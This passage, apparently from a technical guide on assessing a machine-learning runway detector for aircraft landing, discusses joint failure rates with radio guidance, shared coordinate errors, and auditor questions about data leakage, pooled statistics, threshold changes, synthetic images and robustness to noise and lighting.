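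If the radio guidance fails on one approach in 1,000 whatever the weather, it and the detector both fail on at most one approach in 100,000, half the permitted rate. This result doesn't depend on how often each kind of weather occurs, because the 1% limit holds in every cell. A second camera would add almost nothing, since if it fails on 80% of the approaches where the first one fails, both cameras still fail on up to 0.8% of approaches.

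Joint failures that rare are impractical to measure directly, so the applicant has to test each system separately and then look for anything that could make both fail, such as a shared power supply. Runway coordinates are a shared source of error that is easy to overlook. The camera system compares the runway corners in the image with their known positions on the ground, and satellite guidance also needs the runway's position. Bougacha and colleagues found that the corners in an open runway database were usually a few metres off, and sometimes more after repainting. If both systems use the same wrong coordinates, they can both give the same wrong position.

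Wrong boxes need separate treatment from missing ones. Zhu and colleagues explain that aircraft navigation needs integrity as well as accuracy, so the system must detect when its position shouldn't be trusted and warn the crew in time. An empty list of boxes is easy to recognise as a fault, because there is always a runway ahead on an approach, but a box around a taxiway gives no such clue. A box around the wrong runway is also a realistic danger, since about 80% of commercial traffic uses airports with two or more runways, according to Bougacha and colleagues. The one taxiway error in the table may therefore matter more than the ten empty lists, and the assessor should ask for a separate limit on such errors.

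### The assessor's questions

The audit catalogue that Schweighofer and colleagues describe covers machine learning in general. Its 13 functional sections run from defining the use case to documentation, and each lists mistakes that the auditors have seen in practice. Several of these mistakes could easily appear in the evidence for a runway detector.

| Question | Sign of a problem | Evidence to request |
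|---|---|---|
| Has test data leaked into training? | The two sets share airports, dates or flights | The airport, date and aircraft for every recording, and a new test at unused airports |
| Does an average hide a bad cell? | One miss rate for all haze, or percentages without counts | Misses and independent approaches for each cell |
| Did the threshold change after the test? | The test report and the dated plan give different values | The change history, and a new test on sealed data |
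| Do synthetic images count as real ones? | Rare cells are as full as common ones, but have no flight records | Separate results for real, altered and simulated images |
| Did the applicant choose convenient disturbances? | Round limits, with no measurements behind them | Measured variation in each cell, and tests of noise, blur and combinations |
| Is a parameter missing from the domain? | Nearly all recordings share a property that the domain doesn't mention | Results split by that property, and new recordings without it |

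Leakage is the hardest of these to detect from a score because it raises the score. Schweighofer and colleagues report finding images from one video in both the training and test sets. They also mention a well-known pneumonia-detection network whose developers randomly split 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients, so the same patients appeared in both sets. When the developers later separated the patients, performance fell. A random split of landing images would put the same runway in both sets in the same way.

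Leakage can also come from how an applicant collects its data. Suppose every dusk recording comes from one type of aircraft, whose camera always shows the runway slightly left of centre. The detector could learn to rely on that position, and a test with the same aircraft would never reveal it.

Pooling would hide the failing cell in this file completely, since 11 misses in 14,760 approaches is an overall miss rate of only 0.07%.

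If the applicant lowered the threshold to 0.50 and recovered all 11 missed approaches, the failing cell would appear to pass, but the applicant would have used the test set as validation data. The auditors also list missing change histories among their typical findings, and without a change history an assessor may never learn that the threshold had changed.

Synthetic data most often enters the evidence through image filters. Schweighofer and colleagues describe developers who used filters to simulate certain operating conditions instead of recording them, so the network was neither trained nor tested on the real conditions. Developers have an obvious reason to do the same for a cell that might take eight years to fill. If that cell contains exactly 615 approaches, an assessor should ask for the flight numbers to check that the approaches were flown.

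A weakness of this file is that the applicant's sweep and proof covered only brightness. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) used formal verification on an Airbus network and found it considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches*, the runway detector made errors in 29% of images with the strongest artificial fog, 61% with the strongest brightening and 82% with the strongest noise. The strengths aren't comparable across disturbances, but noise clearly belongs in the test, especially at dusk, when the camera collects less light. The assessor should ask for a noise sweep based on dusk recordings from the applicant's own camera.

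The applicant's domain also has no parameter for runway lights, which airports often switch on at dusk. Suppose the assessor asks for the dusk results split by lighting, and only 25 of the 3,690 approaches in the six remaining dusk cells were to unlit runways. The detector found the runway on all 25, but so few approaches support only the claim that its miss rate on unlit runways at dusk is below about 11%. The applicant can record several hundred more approaches to unlit runways for each dusk cell, or add "runway lights on" to the conditions for landing at dusk.
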